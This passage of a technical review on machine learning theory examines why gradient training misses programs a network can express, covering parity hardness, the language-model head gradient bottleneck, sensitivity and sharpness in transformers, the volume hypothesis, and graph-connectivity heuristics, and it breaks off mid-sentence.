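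For parities on 40 bits, suppose J/σ is 100. With exact averages, the 1/m term disappears and the limit is about 60%. A sharper version for parities replaces the fourth root with a square root, which lowers the limit to roughly 50.01%. Very little noise is enough for this. If the same amount were added to the labels instead, rounding would remove it and Gaussian elimination would still work.

With one example per step, however, 1/m is 1 and the formula gives a limit far above 100%, which is no limit at all.

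### One fixed parity from random weights

These bounds average over many subsets, but in practice people train on one fixed rule. A symmetry argument by Abbe and Sandon extends the bounds to some fixed rules. If the distribution of the random starting weights is the same for every input bit, all subsets of a given size are equally hard, so failure on average over them means failure on each. The argument can't show failure on the parity of all n bits, because only one subset has that size.

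Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and normally distributed starting weights, trained by gradient descent with a little noise added at each step. Such a network can compute the parity of any k input bits exactly with k + 1 hidden units. But they proved that, for any single parity with k large enough, training needs exponentially many steps in k to make more than exponentially small progress.

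This happens because a ReLU unit is active on one side of a flat boundary and zero on the other. Flipping one bit of the subset always changes the parity but usually leaves the input on the same side, so each side has nearly equal numbers of odd and even inputs. For a randomly placed boundary, Shoshani and Shamir show that the squared correlation between parity and side averages less than 6e^(−k/4). With k = 40, the typical correlation is below 0.017. A boundary that weights all the bits in the subset equally can have a much higher correlation, of order 1/√k. Useful gradients therefore exist at some settings of the weights, but random initialization almost never produces those settings.

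The theorem helps explain the trend, but its conditions aren't met at the sizes where training first fails. With noise of standard deviation 1, a thousand steps and the smallest sufficient width, they require about 1,700 bits, while training already fails at around 30. The theorem also uses a simplified loss, the negative correlation between output and label. Shoshani and Shamir mention an exception in which noisy gradient descent can partly learn a parity, using a different network with a bump-shaped activation function and whole-number starting weights.

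A stalled run on parity needn't be in a local minimum. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) studies tree tensor networks, which combine their inputs in pairs or small groups by multiplication. These networks can compute every parity, but gradient descent can't learn them all in polynomial time. Yet the paper proves, with a proof checked in Lean, that whenever a perfect program exists, every local minimum with the smallest possible weights is a global one. The difficulty can come from saddle points. At a half-learned parity on n bits, changing the weights by a small amount δ lowers the loss by at most about δ^(n/2), apart from a constant factor. With n = 40 and δ = 0.1, that is 10⁻²⁰, so a way down exists but the slope is far too small to follow.

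### What one example at a time makes possible

Abbe and Sandon also proved a theorem that seems to contradict all this. Suppose some algorithm can learn a family of targets from examples in polynomial time, that is, in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. Then stochastic gradient descent with one example per step can reach nearly the same accuracy in polynomially many steps, on some network of polynomial size with specially built starting weights. The builder doesn't need to know the target. The theorem covers parities, because Gaussian elimination learns them in polynomial time.

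A single example's gradient is (p(x) − h(x))·g(x). It isn't averaged over other examples, so the effect of the label h(x) isn't diluted. The apparent sampling noise in the earlier calculation therefore contains the information that elimination uses, and fifty examples are enough.

The starting weights encode a small computer. Some of its parts do calculations and are designed so that training doesn't change them. Other weights act as memory, and each update writes the current example into them. When the memory holds enough examples, the calculating parts compute the rule from them and apply it to new inputs. A correct prediction produces no update, so the stored examples could be a biased sample. Abbe and Sandon feed in random bits to prevent this, although parities don't need them. The construction also tolerates small errors in the weights, including errors large enough to make gradient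 descent on exact averages fail.

### How batch size and precision decide

Batches in practice lie somewhere between one example and the whole distribution. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, worked out which theorem applies. ("PAC" in the title stands for learning from individual examples, and "SQ" for statistical queries.) They limit each entry of the gradient to between −1 and 1 and round it to a multiple of ρ. The outcome depends on ρ and the batch size b:

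- If bρ is below 1/8, stochastic gradient descent can emulate any learner that uses examples, given a suitable network and start.
- If bρ² is larger than a constant times the logarithm of (steps × weights), it can do no more than a statistical-query learner.

In numbers:

| Precision ρ | Emulation possible | No better than statistical queries |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁻⁷ | b below 16 | b well above 16,000 |
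| 2⁻¹⁰ | b below 128 | b well above 1 million |
| 2⁻²⁴ | b below 2.1 million | b well above 280 trillion |

Their results leave the range in between open.

Emulation with batches works because fine precision lets the procedure recover one example from averages. Suppose a batch has four examples, and the builder has made one entry of the gradient equal the share of them whose first bit is 1. If the rounded entry is 0.48, the true share must be 2/4, because it is a multiple of 1/4 and the error is less than 1/8. The procedure then chooses 0 or 1 at random in proportion to the shares, draws a new batch, and looks only at examples that begin with the chosen bit. It adds further bits in the same way until exactly one example in a batch matches all the bits chosen so far. The averages then give the rest of that example. This is slow. The bound for recovering 50 examples of 40 bits with a 1% risk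 of failure is about two million batches.

The table is only a rough guide to real training, because computers round numbers in proportion to their size rather than to a fixed grid. But it suggests that training with batches of a few thousand examples in single precision (roughly 2⁻²⁴) is well within the range where emulation is possible. Lower bounds for statistical queries therefore don't show that such training must fail on parity for every architecture and initialization.

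### Why ordinary networks may still fall short

The universality theorem doesn't apply to a given network with ordinary random weights, because the builder chooses both the architecture and the starting weights. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues also use a special activation function with five straight pieces. ReLU would work too, but only if some weights stayed fixed during training. The 1,680-weight network for parity differs from the one they construct, so the theorem gives no guarantee for it. Even with the builder's architecture, starting from random weights would change the training procedure and hence the reachable set.

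The theorem also guarantees less than bounded optimality. The emulating network does as well as an efficient learner could, which may be far worse than the best program its architecture can run. For example, a large enough network can run an encryption routine with any secret key built into its weights, so if such a routine generates the labels, the network can run a program with zero loss. But if the encryption is secure, no efficient learner can find that program from examples, so a network that emulates an efficient learner can't either.

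Experiments and partial proofs suggest that gradient training fails to learn large parities when it starts from random weights and uses one example per step. Abbe and Sandon conjecture that training fails, even without added noise, whenever the target has almost no correlation with the functions that randomly initialised networks compute.

They expect most tasks with images or sounds to be different. For example, whether a photo was taken outdoors correlates with whether its top left pixel is sky blue, and a random network's output probably correlates a little with that pixel. Training can start from that weak correlation. They expect more trouble with global properties, such as whether a large graph is connected when no small part of it hints at the answer.

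The calculation also suggests a test for a particular network. The gradient is computed twice at the same weights and on the same large batch, once with the true labels and once with coin-flip labels. Under squared loss, the average difference between the two gradients equals the signal. If this difference is no larger than the sampling noise and training stalls at chance level, a weak signal is a likely cause. For a three-bit parity on 40 inputs, a signal of 1% of G would start to show at around 10,000 examples, but no practical batch would reveal the signal for a random parity on all 40 bits.

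### A bottleneck at the output of language models

A different mechanism may affect the last layer of a language model, the *head*. The head multiplies a list of D numbers, the hidden state, by a table W to give a score for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary. In the backward pass, the same table compresses the gradient for the V scores into only D numbers. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, argue that this compression makes training less efficient and can make even trivial patterns unlearnable.

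Godey and Artzi tested the idea on SpamLang, an artificial language in which every sequence repeats a single random symbol. After the first symbol, a model only has to copy. They prove that a hidden state of just two numbers is enough for any vocabulary size. They give each symbol its own point on a circle and point the hidden state at the right one. As the hidden state's magnitude grows, the right symbol's probability gets closer to 1.

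If the hidden state had only two numbers and the vocabulary were large, the symbols' points would be so close together that the hidden state would need a length in the billions. The models tested had D = 576, which is enough to keep the points well apart. Suppose each symbol gets a random list of 576 entries, each 1 or −1, and the hidden state equals the right symbol's list. The right symbol then scores 576, while the highest-scoring of 131,071 wrong symbols typically scores about 110. L_BO is therefore practically zero at every vocabulary size tested.

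The transformer had 30 layers and 106 million weights, not counting the token tables. It trained for 5,000 steps on batches of 128 sequences of 64 tokens each, or about 41 million tokens in total. The vocabulary ranged from 1,024 to 131,072 symbols. Training worked at most learning rates with small vocabularies, but it became more sensitive to the learning rate as the vocabulary grew, and at the largest sizes it didn't converge properly at any rate tested. When generating text from a single starting symbol, the model with a 16,384-symbol vocabulary repeated the symbol correctly. The model with 32,768 symbols kept switching to other symbols, and the one with 131,072 lost the pattern almost immediately.

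Godey and Artzi also measured the compression in existing models, including GPT-2, Llama 3 and Qwen 3. Between 95% and 99% of the length of the score gradient lay in directions that W doesn't pass back. The part that gets through has 14–31% of the original length, rather than 1–5%, because the two parts are perpendicular and so their squared lengths add up. This agrees with their reported cosine similarities of about 0.1 to 0.3.

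Backpropagation still computes the exact slope for every weight despite the compression. The missing directions are changes to the scores that no small change to the hidden state could produce. For parity, by contrast, the exact slopes contain almost no information about the target.

Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, accepts the compression but disputes that it does harm. In SpamLang's largest setting, each symbol occurs about 300 times but in only about 4.9 independent sequences, because all 64 positions in a sequence repeat the same symbol. Murugan trained a simple model to map each symbol to a fixed partner, using 131,072 training positions in every run. Accuracy reached 100% with sequences of length 1, where each symbol appeared in 128 separate sequences, but was 26.6% with sequences of length 64, where each appeared in only two.

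This plausibly explains much of the SpamLang failure, but perhaps not all of it. Godey and Artzi also ran versions in which the input and output shared a token table, and saw little difference. With a shared table, passing the input straight through would give the right symbol the highest score even if the vectors were random, so the model shouldn't have to learn every symbol separately. A run with 131,072 symbols and many more separate sequences would help settle this. If its loss fell to zero, the original gap came from too small a training budget for the vocabulary.

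The other main evidence comes from Godey and Artzi, who trained eight larger models, each with about two billion weights, on 11 billion tokens of ordinary text. The models had the same transformer layers and a vocabulary of 49,152. Each model's head was split into two tables with a narrow middle, whose width ranged from 32 to 4,096. The model with the widest middle reached the final loss of the one with the narrowest about 16 times faster. But a narrower middle also limits which scores the model can produce, so the eight architectures have different best programs, and the results mix architecture gaps with training gaps.

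Murugan separated the two effects in a much smaller model, with 2.26 million weights and D = 96. Halving the rank of the head, the number of independent directions it can use, raised the loss by 0.180. Keeping the full head and halving only the rank of the gradient it passed back raised the loss by 0.059, about a third as much. Adding thousands of output tokens that were never correct increased V sixteenfold but made no difference. Murugan also notes that the missing directions still help train the head itself. Removing them from its updates raised the loss of an even smaller model by 0.625.

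These results weaken the case for a harmful bottleneck, but the models were about a thousand times smaller than Godey and Artzi's. The test also removed directions that normally reach the hidden state, so it doesn't show whether restoring the missing ones would help. Murugan tried several extra routes for the missing directions, and none reliably beat well-tuned ordinary training. Godey and Artzi's attempts to fix the bottleneck slowed training. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) treats the bottleneck as real and adds a second path for predictions and gradients, which changes the architecture.

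## Checking whether the best program is rare or fragile

Training can miss the best program even when the gradient is informative. The weights that implement the program may fill so little of weight space that random starts are never near them. They may also lie in such a sharp minimum that a slight error in the weights ruins the program. Most research on these two problems concerns transformers that read strings of bits, where a task's sensitivity predicts much of the difficulty.

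### Three functions on a short string

A function's sensitivity on a string is the number of single-bit flips that change its output. On strings of three bits, every flip changes the parity, so parity has a sensitivity of 3 on all eight strings. A function that returns the first bit has a sensitivity of 1 on every string, because flipping the other bits never changes the output. Majority returns 1 if the string has more ones than zeros. No single flip changes it on 000 or 111, but two of the three flips do on 001, since 101 and 011 have more ones than zeros. The other five mixed strings also have a sensitivity of 2, so majority's average sensitivity is 12/8, or 1.5.

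| Function | Average sensitivity, 3 bits | Average sensitivity, 100 bits | 100-bit strings with zero sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 3 | 100 | none |
| Majority | 1.5 | about 8 | 84% |
| First bit | 1 | 1 | none |

According to *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026), the sensitivity theory predicts that a task is hard for transformers if its average sensitivity grows in proportion to the input length. Parity meets this condition, but majority doesn't, because its average sensitivity grows only like the square root of the length. The theory covers only yes-or-no functions of uniformly random bits, and it can miss tasks that are hard for other reasons. For example, the parity of ten bits at fixed positions has an average sensitivity of 10 at every input length, so the theory doesn't predict that it is hard, although its gradient signal is very weak.

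Sensitivity also helps show whether a failure on parity is an architecture gap. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, proved that no one-layer transformer computes parity at every length. In one layer, attention at the last position produces ratios of sums that are linear in the input bits. The answer depends on a fixed number of these sums, which limits its average sensitivity to about √n, apart from logarithmic factors, while parity has an average sensitivity of n. They also built a four-layer transformer that computes parity at every length, with softmax attention and no layer normalisation. So a one-layer transformer's failure on long enough strings is an architecture gap, while a four-layer transformer's failure may be a training gap.

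### Why the weights for parity are fragile

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, attribute the difficulty to how transformers combine positions. Attention takes an average, so changing one of n bits usually moves the result by only about 1/n. Attention can concentrate on a single position, which is enough to read the first bit, but it can't concentrate on all positions at once. To compute parity, the network must therefore turn a very small shift into the opposite answer.

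Layer normalisation can do this. It subtracts the mean from a list of numbers and divides by their standard deviation, so if the numbers are nearly equal, it greatly enlarges their differences. Write B for the product of the largest such enlargements across the layers (each with 1 added for technical reasons). Hahn and Rofin prove that

C · E[B²] ≥ (average sensitivity)/√(n log n) − H/n

where H is the number of attention heads per layer and C depends on the sizes of the weights and position codes. For parity, the main term on the right is about 4.7 at 100 bits and 33 at 10,000 bits, so either C or B has to grow. For majority at 100 bits it is only 0.4, and it doesn't grow with length. (The four-layer construction manages without layer normalisation, but its position codes may grow with the input length, and C includes their size.)

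A list of two numbers shows why large enlargements are fragile. Suppose the list is (0.01, −0.01) for one input and (−0.01, 0.01) for another. Layer normalisation turns these into (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which are easy to tell apart. If a bias raises the first number by 0.05, the lists become (0.06, −0.01) and (0.04, 0.01). Both then normalise to (1, −1), so the two inputs can no longer be told apart.

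The general proof works the same way. A random change to the bias before each layer normalisation almost always spreads the numbers out, because very few directions in a high-dimensional space keep them nearly equal. Layer normalisation then enlarges their differences less, and the network's average sensitivity grows more slowly than n. Parity has average sensitivity n, and two functions with very different average sensitivities must disagree on many inputs, so the altered network no longer computes parity.

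Hahn and Rofin measure fragility with *sharpness*, the average squared change in the output when the weights move a small distance ρ in a random direction. If a network is more than twelve times as wide as it is deep and its outputs are 1 and −1, its sharpness on very long inputs is at least its average sensitivity divided by the input length, minus a term that shrinks exponentially with width. For parity, this lower bound is about 1, so after the weights move, the network is no more accurate than one that always outputs 0, which has a squared error of 1.

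The theorem takes the length to infinity before shrinking ρ to zero. At a fixed length, a small enough change to the weights is normally harmless, but the theorem rules out a single size of change that is harmless at every length.

### What the experiments measured

To test this, Hahn and Rofin trained two-layer transformers of width 128 on strings of 4 to 30 bits, with ten random starts for each function and length. They discarded runs that hadn't converged, then added normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to all the weights except the position codes, which they left out because their number depends on the string length.

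| Function | Increase in sharpness per extra bit | Correlation of sharpness with length |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | 0.050 | 0.88 |
| Majority | 0.0018 | 0.67 |
| First bit | 0.000064 | 0.16 |
| Mean of the bits | −0.000019 | −0.07 |

For parity, sharpness was already near 1 at about 30 bits. In 39 runs that learned parity on 25 bits, sharpness jumped just as the loss fell to zero. It later came down, but not to zero.

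When the transformer wrote out the parity of each prefix in turn, sharpness stayed low even for inputs of around 300 bits. Each step depends on only the previous parity and one new bit, so its sensitivity is small. This fits the theory well, since the final answer is the same and only the sensitivity of each step has changed.

Hahn and Rofin also trained transformers on part of the table of a random ten-bit function. The networks' predictions for the missing entries produced a less sensitive function than the true one. When new transformers were trained on the complete table of each function, sharpness was lower for the predicted function than for the true one. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) connects parity-like functions of many bits with larger weights and stronger curvature of the loss, which is consistent with this result.

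But none of this proves that training can't reach a steep minimum. The theorem describes the loss around the weights but not the path training takes. The measurements come only from runs that succeeded, so they can't show how often steepness prevents success.

### Random transformers on long inputs

*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) is a study of how much of weight space a function fills. The analysis uses the whole distribution of sensitivity over strings instead of its average. It requires a transformer to score every "yes" string at least some margin ξ and every "no" string at most −ξ.

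They draw the weights at random from a bounded region and leave out the small constant that software adds in layer normalisation to avoid dividing by zero. With probability 1, the transformer then has at least

N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5)

strings with zero sensitivity at every sufficiently large length N, where D is the width and L the number of layers. Parity and first bit have no such strings, so a random transformer fails on both once the input is long enough. The theorem doesn't exclude majority, which has exponentially many. Kövér and colleagues conjecture that the weights for majority fill a positive volume.

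The proof starts with a single string. For nearly all weights, the enlargements in layer normalisation stay moderate on that string and its neighbours, so one flip affects the score less as the string gets longer. Changing a "yes" to a "no" requires the score to move by at least 2ξ, so one flip can't change the answer once the string is long enough. The chance that too few strings behave this way falls so quickly with length that the sum over all lengths is finite, which implies that only finitely many lengths are exceptions.

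A function chosen by coin flips has at least one string with zero sensitivity only about 63% of the time, so the fact that most functions have such strings doesn't fully explain this. In experiments with 100-bit strings, random transformers had sensitivities close to zero on most strings under all four ways of drawing the weights.

But "sufficiently large" can mean very large. For a two-layer transformer of width 128, the formula gives N^26.75. At 100 bits this is about 10^53, but there are only about 10^30 strings of that length. The formula exceeds the number of strings until about 206 bits, so the theorem can't take effect before then and may not until much later. For width 1,024, the same calculation gives a minimum of nearly 2,900 bits.

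The claim of zero volume also applies only to weights that work at every input length. If a transformer computes the first bit of every 100-bit string with some margin, small changes to its weights normally leave its answers unchanged, so the weights that run the program at that length fill a nonzero volume.

The small constant in layer normalisation also matters. When it is above zero, as it is in ordinary software, it limits how much normalisation can enlarge its input. Kövér and colleagues prove that with this limit, bounded weights and a fixed margin, no setting of the weights can compute a function that depends on its input once the input is long enough. At those lengths the network cannot compute even majority, and the failure is an architecture gap.

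### From random weights to trained weights

Kövér and colleagues trained transformers on 10,000 strings of 100 bits. Every model trained on first bit or majority learned its function perfectly, but the models trained on parity did not. The first-bit function is in the class that random transformers almost surely miss in the limit, yet at 100 bits training finds it reliably, with no training gap in accuracy.

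Their argument for trained networks is partly Bayesian. If we draw weights at random and keep only those that fit the data, a set of weights that had zero probability before the filtering still has zero probability after it. But gradient descent moves weights instead of filtering them. In the earlier one-unit example, a random draw has zero probability of landing on w = 1, yet gradient flow converges to that value from every positive starting point.

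When the loss is smooth and gradient flow stops after a finite time, a spread-out random start has zero probability of ending in a set of zero volume. It can end very close to one, which may be enough at 100 bits. The remaining error matters more on much longer strings, especially for parity, where the tolerated error shrinks with length. So the theorem is a reason to expect failure on inputs far longer than those in training, but only weak evidence about the training gap at a given moderate length.

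### The volume account

The *volume hypothesis* applies the idea to networks in general. It holds that most of the weights that fit the training data, by volume, also do well on new data. Almost any method that fits the data would then return a good program, and little of that program's quality would be due to gradient descent. Because the hypothesis concerns only weights that fit the data, it allows a program to be very rare among all weights and still be common among those that fit 10,000 examples of it.

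*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) gave early evidence that two variants of stochastic gradient descent find functions about as often as uniform sampling of the weights that fit the training data would. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) compared trained networks with ten billion random draws of the weights, on functions of seven bits with 32 of the 128 possible inputs as training data. Functions that were more common among the random networks that fit the training data were also more common after training.

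*Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023) tested the idea with *guess-and-check*, which draws random weights until a network fits all its training examples. It concluded that good performance on new data doesn't depend strongly on the optimiser. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced much of the similarity between the two methods' results to the starting weights. With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, stochastic gradient descent reached 83.6% accuracy on new images and guess-and-check reached 82.8%. But the starting weights were so large that the loss became tiny as soon as the network classified its training images correctly, and training almost stopped. With standard starting weights, gradient descent reached 96.3%. Guess-and-check didn't improve, because rescaling a layer in these ReLU networks doesn't change their answers.

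Peleg and Hein also found that extra width helped gradient descent but not guess-and-check, while extra depth harmed both. All their experiments used very few training examples, because the number of guesses needed grows exponentially with the size of the training set.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, got around this limit for networks whose weights are all 1 or −1. Their algorithm walks randomly through the weight settings, steering away from combinations of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often. This lets it estimate how many settings have each combination without finding them by blind guessing. The results for their basic network on handwritten digits were:

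| Training images | Typical random network that fits | Gradient descent | Difference, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

The difference generally shrank with more data, but for a deeper network on the same digits, it fell from 25.7 points to 8.3 and then rose to 12.6. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. Even with 600 images, networks trained by gradient descent were clearly better than a typical network that fit the training data.

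There is also a proven case in which volume isn't enough. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that reconstruct a table of numbers from a few weighted sums of its entries. The table has low rank, so a few patterns determine all of it. As the network gets wider, guess-and-check becomes no better on new data than a random network that never saw the training data, while earlier proofs show that gradient descent can do well. But with linear units and suitably scaled random weights, guess-and-check approaches perfect performance as layers are added.

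### From short programs to numbers of examples

If volume matters, a short program should need few examples, because it fixes few of a large network's weights. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) makes this precise. Let p be the probability that one random draw of the weights computes the right function. Guess-and-check then has an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of examples is at least

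(−log p + 3 log(2/δ)) / ε

The procedure finds the right function within about 1/p guesses, so it is choosing from a list of roughly that length. The number of examples it needs grows with the logarithm of the list's length.

Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026), in *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity*, apply this bound to transformers through C-RASP, a variant of the RASP language with counting and yes-or-no operations. One C-RASP program recognises balanced brackets by checking that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones and that the two counts are equal at the end. A narrow transformer can run this program. A wider transformer can also run it if some of its weights copy the narrow network and others are zero so that the spare units don't interfere, and the remaining weights can take any value.

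If M weights need particular values and each weight has Q possible values, p is at least Q^(−M). M grows in proportion to depth times width, while the total number of weights grows with depth times width squared. For the bracket program in a seven-layer transformer of width 128, M is about 85,000, ignoring a small constant in the construction. With 16-bit weights and an error of 1%, the bound requires about 94 million strings. Doubling the width roughly doubles this number, but would quadruple it if the bound counted every weight.

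The figure is probably far too high, because the proof counts only one way of placing the narrow program inside the wide network. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues haven't tested the bound in experiments. The bound also assumes guess-and-check, which could need an enormous number of guesses, so it doesn't show that gradient descent learns the program.

### Telling volume from gradient paths

If volume decides the outcome, the optimiser and the scale of the starting weights should matter little once a network fits its data. Training should also find each function about as often as randomly sampled weights that fit the data do. An account based on gradient paths doesn't predict this match. The seven-bit experiments support the volume account here, while Peleg and Hein's jump from 83.6% to 96.3% is evidence that the path matters.

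The 1,680-weight network from the previous section can compute any parity on 40 bits with whole-number weights. If each weight has 64 possible values, then p, the share of weight settings that compute a given parity, is at least 64^(−1680), and the bound guarantees an error below 10%, with 99% probability, from about 70,000 examples. So most weight settings that fit that many examples are nearly right. Gradient training from a random start can still fail, because the gradient is too weak to lead it to any of them. The volume of weight settings that compute a program may therefore explain which fitting program training returns, but not whether training finds one.

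A direct test could use functions of seven bits, which are small enough to measure both volume and signal. Researchers could estimate each function's volume, meaning its share of the fitting weights, from random draws, and measure its signal from the gradient at the start of training. They could then train on pairs of functions that differ in one quantity but are similar in the other. If success followed volume in both kinds of pair, the training path would matter little, but if it followed the signal, volume would be the weaker explanation.

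### A perturbation test

A tester can measure fragility in a network that already does the task, whether trained or hand-built. The tester adds independent normal noise to every weight except the position codes, and averages the rise in loss over many noise draws and inputs. Repeating this at several input lengths, say 10, 20 and 30 bits, shows whether the rise grows with length. Using one network at all lengths comes closest to the theorem, but using a separate network trained for each length also works, as in Hahn and Rofin's experiments.

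An easy function such as majority, learned by the same architecture, is a useful control. If the loss rises faster with length for the target than for majority, sensitivity is a likely cause. If it rises sharply for both at every length, the noise may be too large. Noise of 0.02 per weight moves a network with a million weights a total distance of about 20, so testing several noise levels is better than testing one. Ideally, the noise should be proportional to the typical size of the weights in each layer, because rescaling the weights can change how steeply the loss rises without changing the network's program.

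The test measures damage before any retraining, whereas the sign flips in the Game of Life networks tested whether training could recover. It also samples only the neighbourhood of one solution. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) estimates a related quantity, the volume of the region around trained weights in which the network behaves similarly. A small region doesn't mean the program is rare overall, since distant weights may compute the same function.

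If the loss hardly rises but training from random starts still fails, steepness is an unlikely cause, and the gradient signal is worth checking next. If the loss rises steeply, the tester still needs to measure the success rate from many random starts, because training can reach a steep minimum, as Hahn and Rofin's transformers did for 25-bit parity in 39 runs.

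## Checking whether the training data favour a different program

Weak gradients and steep minima can keep training from reaching a program with a lower loss, but sometimes the intended program doesn't have the lowest loss on the training data. Bounded optimality ranks programs by expected loss on a stated distribution, so a network that misses the intended algorithm may still be the best its architecture allows. It is easy to misjudge whether it is the best by testing the network on inputs that were rare in its training data.

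### Connected nodes in a graph

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of them. Two nodes are connected if a path of edges leads from one to the other. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to decide whether two nodes are connected, for every pair of nodes in a graph at once. The input is a table A with a 1 for every edge and along the diagonal, so each node counts as its own neighbour.

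Each layer of attention can triple the distance the network covers. Suppose every node has a list of the nodes within r steps of it. Attention can give two nodes a positive score if their lists overlap, which happens when they are at most 2r steps apart. Each node then adds up the lists of all the nodes it has a positive score with, and those lists reach r steps further, so its new list covers 3r steps. Starting from direct neighbours, one layer covers 3 steps, two cover 9, and L layers cover 3^L. The layers compute powers of the table A, and the entries of these powers count the walks between two nodes.

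Ye and colleagues proved that an L-layer model with suitable weights is right on every graph of diameter up to 3^L, where the diameter is the longest distance between any two connected nodes. The proof is for a simplified transformer that has only attention layers and uses ReLU instead of softmax. Every setting of nonnegative weights fails on some graph of diameter 3^L + 1, provided the graphs have enough nodes (23 are enough for two layers). Trained models hit the same limits even though their weights could be negative. They were reliable only for pairs of nodes up to 9 steps apart with two layers and 27 with three.

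They also trained a standard two-layer transformer on a billion random graphs with 20 nodes, where each possible edge was present with probability 0.08. On new graphs of the same kind, the network got every pair right in almost every graph. On graphs made of two separate chains of ten nodes, it got almost none entirely right. It also failed on graphs made of two separate cliques, groups in which every node has an edge to every other. Overfitting to a small sample can't explain these failures, because each training graph appeared only once. Tuning the training settings and adding layers didn't help.

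Two chains of ten nodes turn up only about three times in a billion such random graphs, so failing on all of them adds almost nothing to the expected loss. The failure may therefore not be a training gap, even though no two connected nodes in those chains are more than 9 steps apart.

### How the algorithm and the heuristic compete

The right answer doesn't depend on how the nodes are numbered. Ye and colleagues proved that if each layer has this symmetry and no negative weights, its weights split into two parts. The algorithmic part compares nodes only by their shared neighbours and builds up the powers of A. The heuristic part produces scores from the nodes' degrees (how many edges each node has), regardless of which nodes are joined.

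In a random graph, two nodes with many edges probably both belong to the largest connected group, so degrees are a good clue to whether two nodes are connected. Degrees are useless for this in a graph made of two separate cliques of ten nodes, because every node has nine edges. All 190 pairs therefore have the same degrees, although 100 of them are unconnected.

The proof of how the parts compete looks at the slope of the expected loss as the heuristic part grows. The model turns its score z for a pair into a probability φ = 1 − e^(−αz) that the pair is connected, where α is a positive constant. Write D for how fast the pair's score rises as the heuristic part grows, which is never negative. The slope is then

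α · E[ sum of D over unconnected pairs − sum of D·(1 − φ)/φ over connected pairs ]

In this formula, a connected pair has a weight of 0.01 if the model gives it a probability of 0.99, but a weight of 99 if the probability is 0.01, which is enough to outweigh 99 unconnected pairs with the same D. Early in training, nearly all connected pairs have low probabilities, so both parts grow. In a one-layer model, this phase took about 200 of 10,000 steps. Afterwards, the nearby pairs have probabilities close to 1 and therefore little weight. If the algorithm can reach all connected pairs, the unconnected pairs then outweigh them and the heuristic part shrinks. If the algorithm can't reach some connected pairs, those pairs keep their large weights and can make the heuristic part grow.

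The pure algorithm gives connected pairs beyond its reach a score of exactly zero, so their logarithmic loss is infinite, or very large if the model has a small minimum probability. If the distribution contains such pairs, adding a little of the heuristic lowers the expected loss. The pure algorithm is then not the bounded-optimal program for this loss, so the result concerns the loss itself as well as training.

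Such pairs are rare in the 20-node graphs. By a rough count, at most one pair in 750 is connected only by paths of more than nine steps. It is uncertain whether they are common enough to explain the large failure on chains. The proof that the heuristic part disappears also assumes that the unconnected pairs outweigh the connected ones at the end of training, without deriving this from the distribution of graphs. The theorem that single graphs of large diameter strengthen the heuristic covers only connected graphs, which make up less than 3% of the 20-node graphs. But the slope formula does apply to distant pairs inside a disconnected graph, so the same mechanism probably operates there.

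### What happens with restricted graphs

When Ye and colleagues trained the same standard transformer only on graphs of diameter 9 or less, it generalised to the two chains and did better on the cliques. In the simplified one-layer model, training on graphs of diameter up to 3 raised the algorithmic part's share of the weights (measured by their squared size) to nearly 100%. When a small proportion of the training graphs exceeded that limit, the model still got all the two-chain graphs right as long as the algorithmic part's share stayed above roughly 90%.

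The result shows that the standard architecture can run a program that handles the chains. It doesn't show that the original run had a training gap, because the restriction also changed which program is best. On graphs within the limit, the algorithm gives every unconnected pair a score of zero and every connected pair a positive score. Scaling up the weights then brings its loss as close to zero as the numerical precision allows, so it is bounded-optimal on those graphs.

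Too strict a limit on graph diameter causes a different failure. One-layer models trained only on graphs of diameter up to 2 solved short chains but not longer ones that were still within their capacity. On the training graphs, a program that looks only two steps ahead does as well as one that looks three steps ahead, so a network that learns the two-step program has no training gap on those graphs.

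### Regression with a limited set of tasks

In-context regression is a second case, in which the intended program appears and then disappears. In the version from the earlier section, where the best program for linear attention was a single gradient step, every prompt had a new hidden list of coefficients. In 2023, Raventós and colleagues studied a variant that draws a fixed pool of M lists, called tasks, before training and uses only those.

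Two formulas describe what a network might do. Ridge regression estimates the coefficients from the examples alone, so it works on new tasks. The memorising predictor averages the M lists of coefficients in the training pool, giving more weight to lists that fit the examples better. Suppose there is one coefficient, the noise has variance 0.125, and the pool contains the tasks 1 and 3. If a prompt shows the example (1, 2.8), ridge regression estimates 2.49, while the memorising predictor gives almost exactly 3, which is right if the task came from the pool. If the true coefficient is instead 2.2, which isn't in the pool, and the example is (1, 2.2), ridge regression estimates 1.96 and the memorising predictor gives 2.92.

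For any finite pool, the memorising predictor, not ridge regression, is Bayes-optimal on the training distribution. The two predictors become more alike as M grows.

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights on tasks with eight coefficients:

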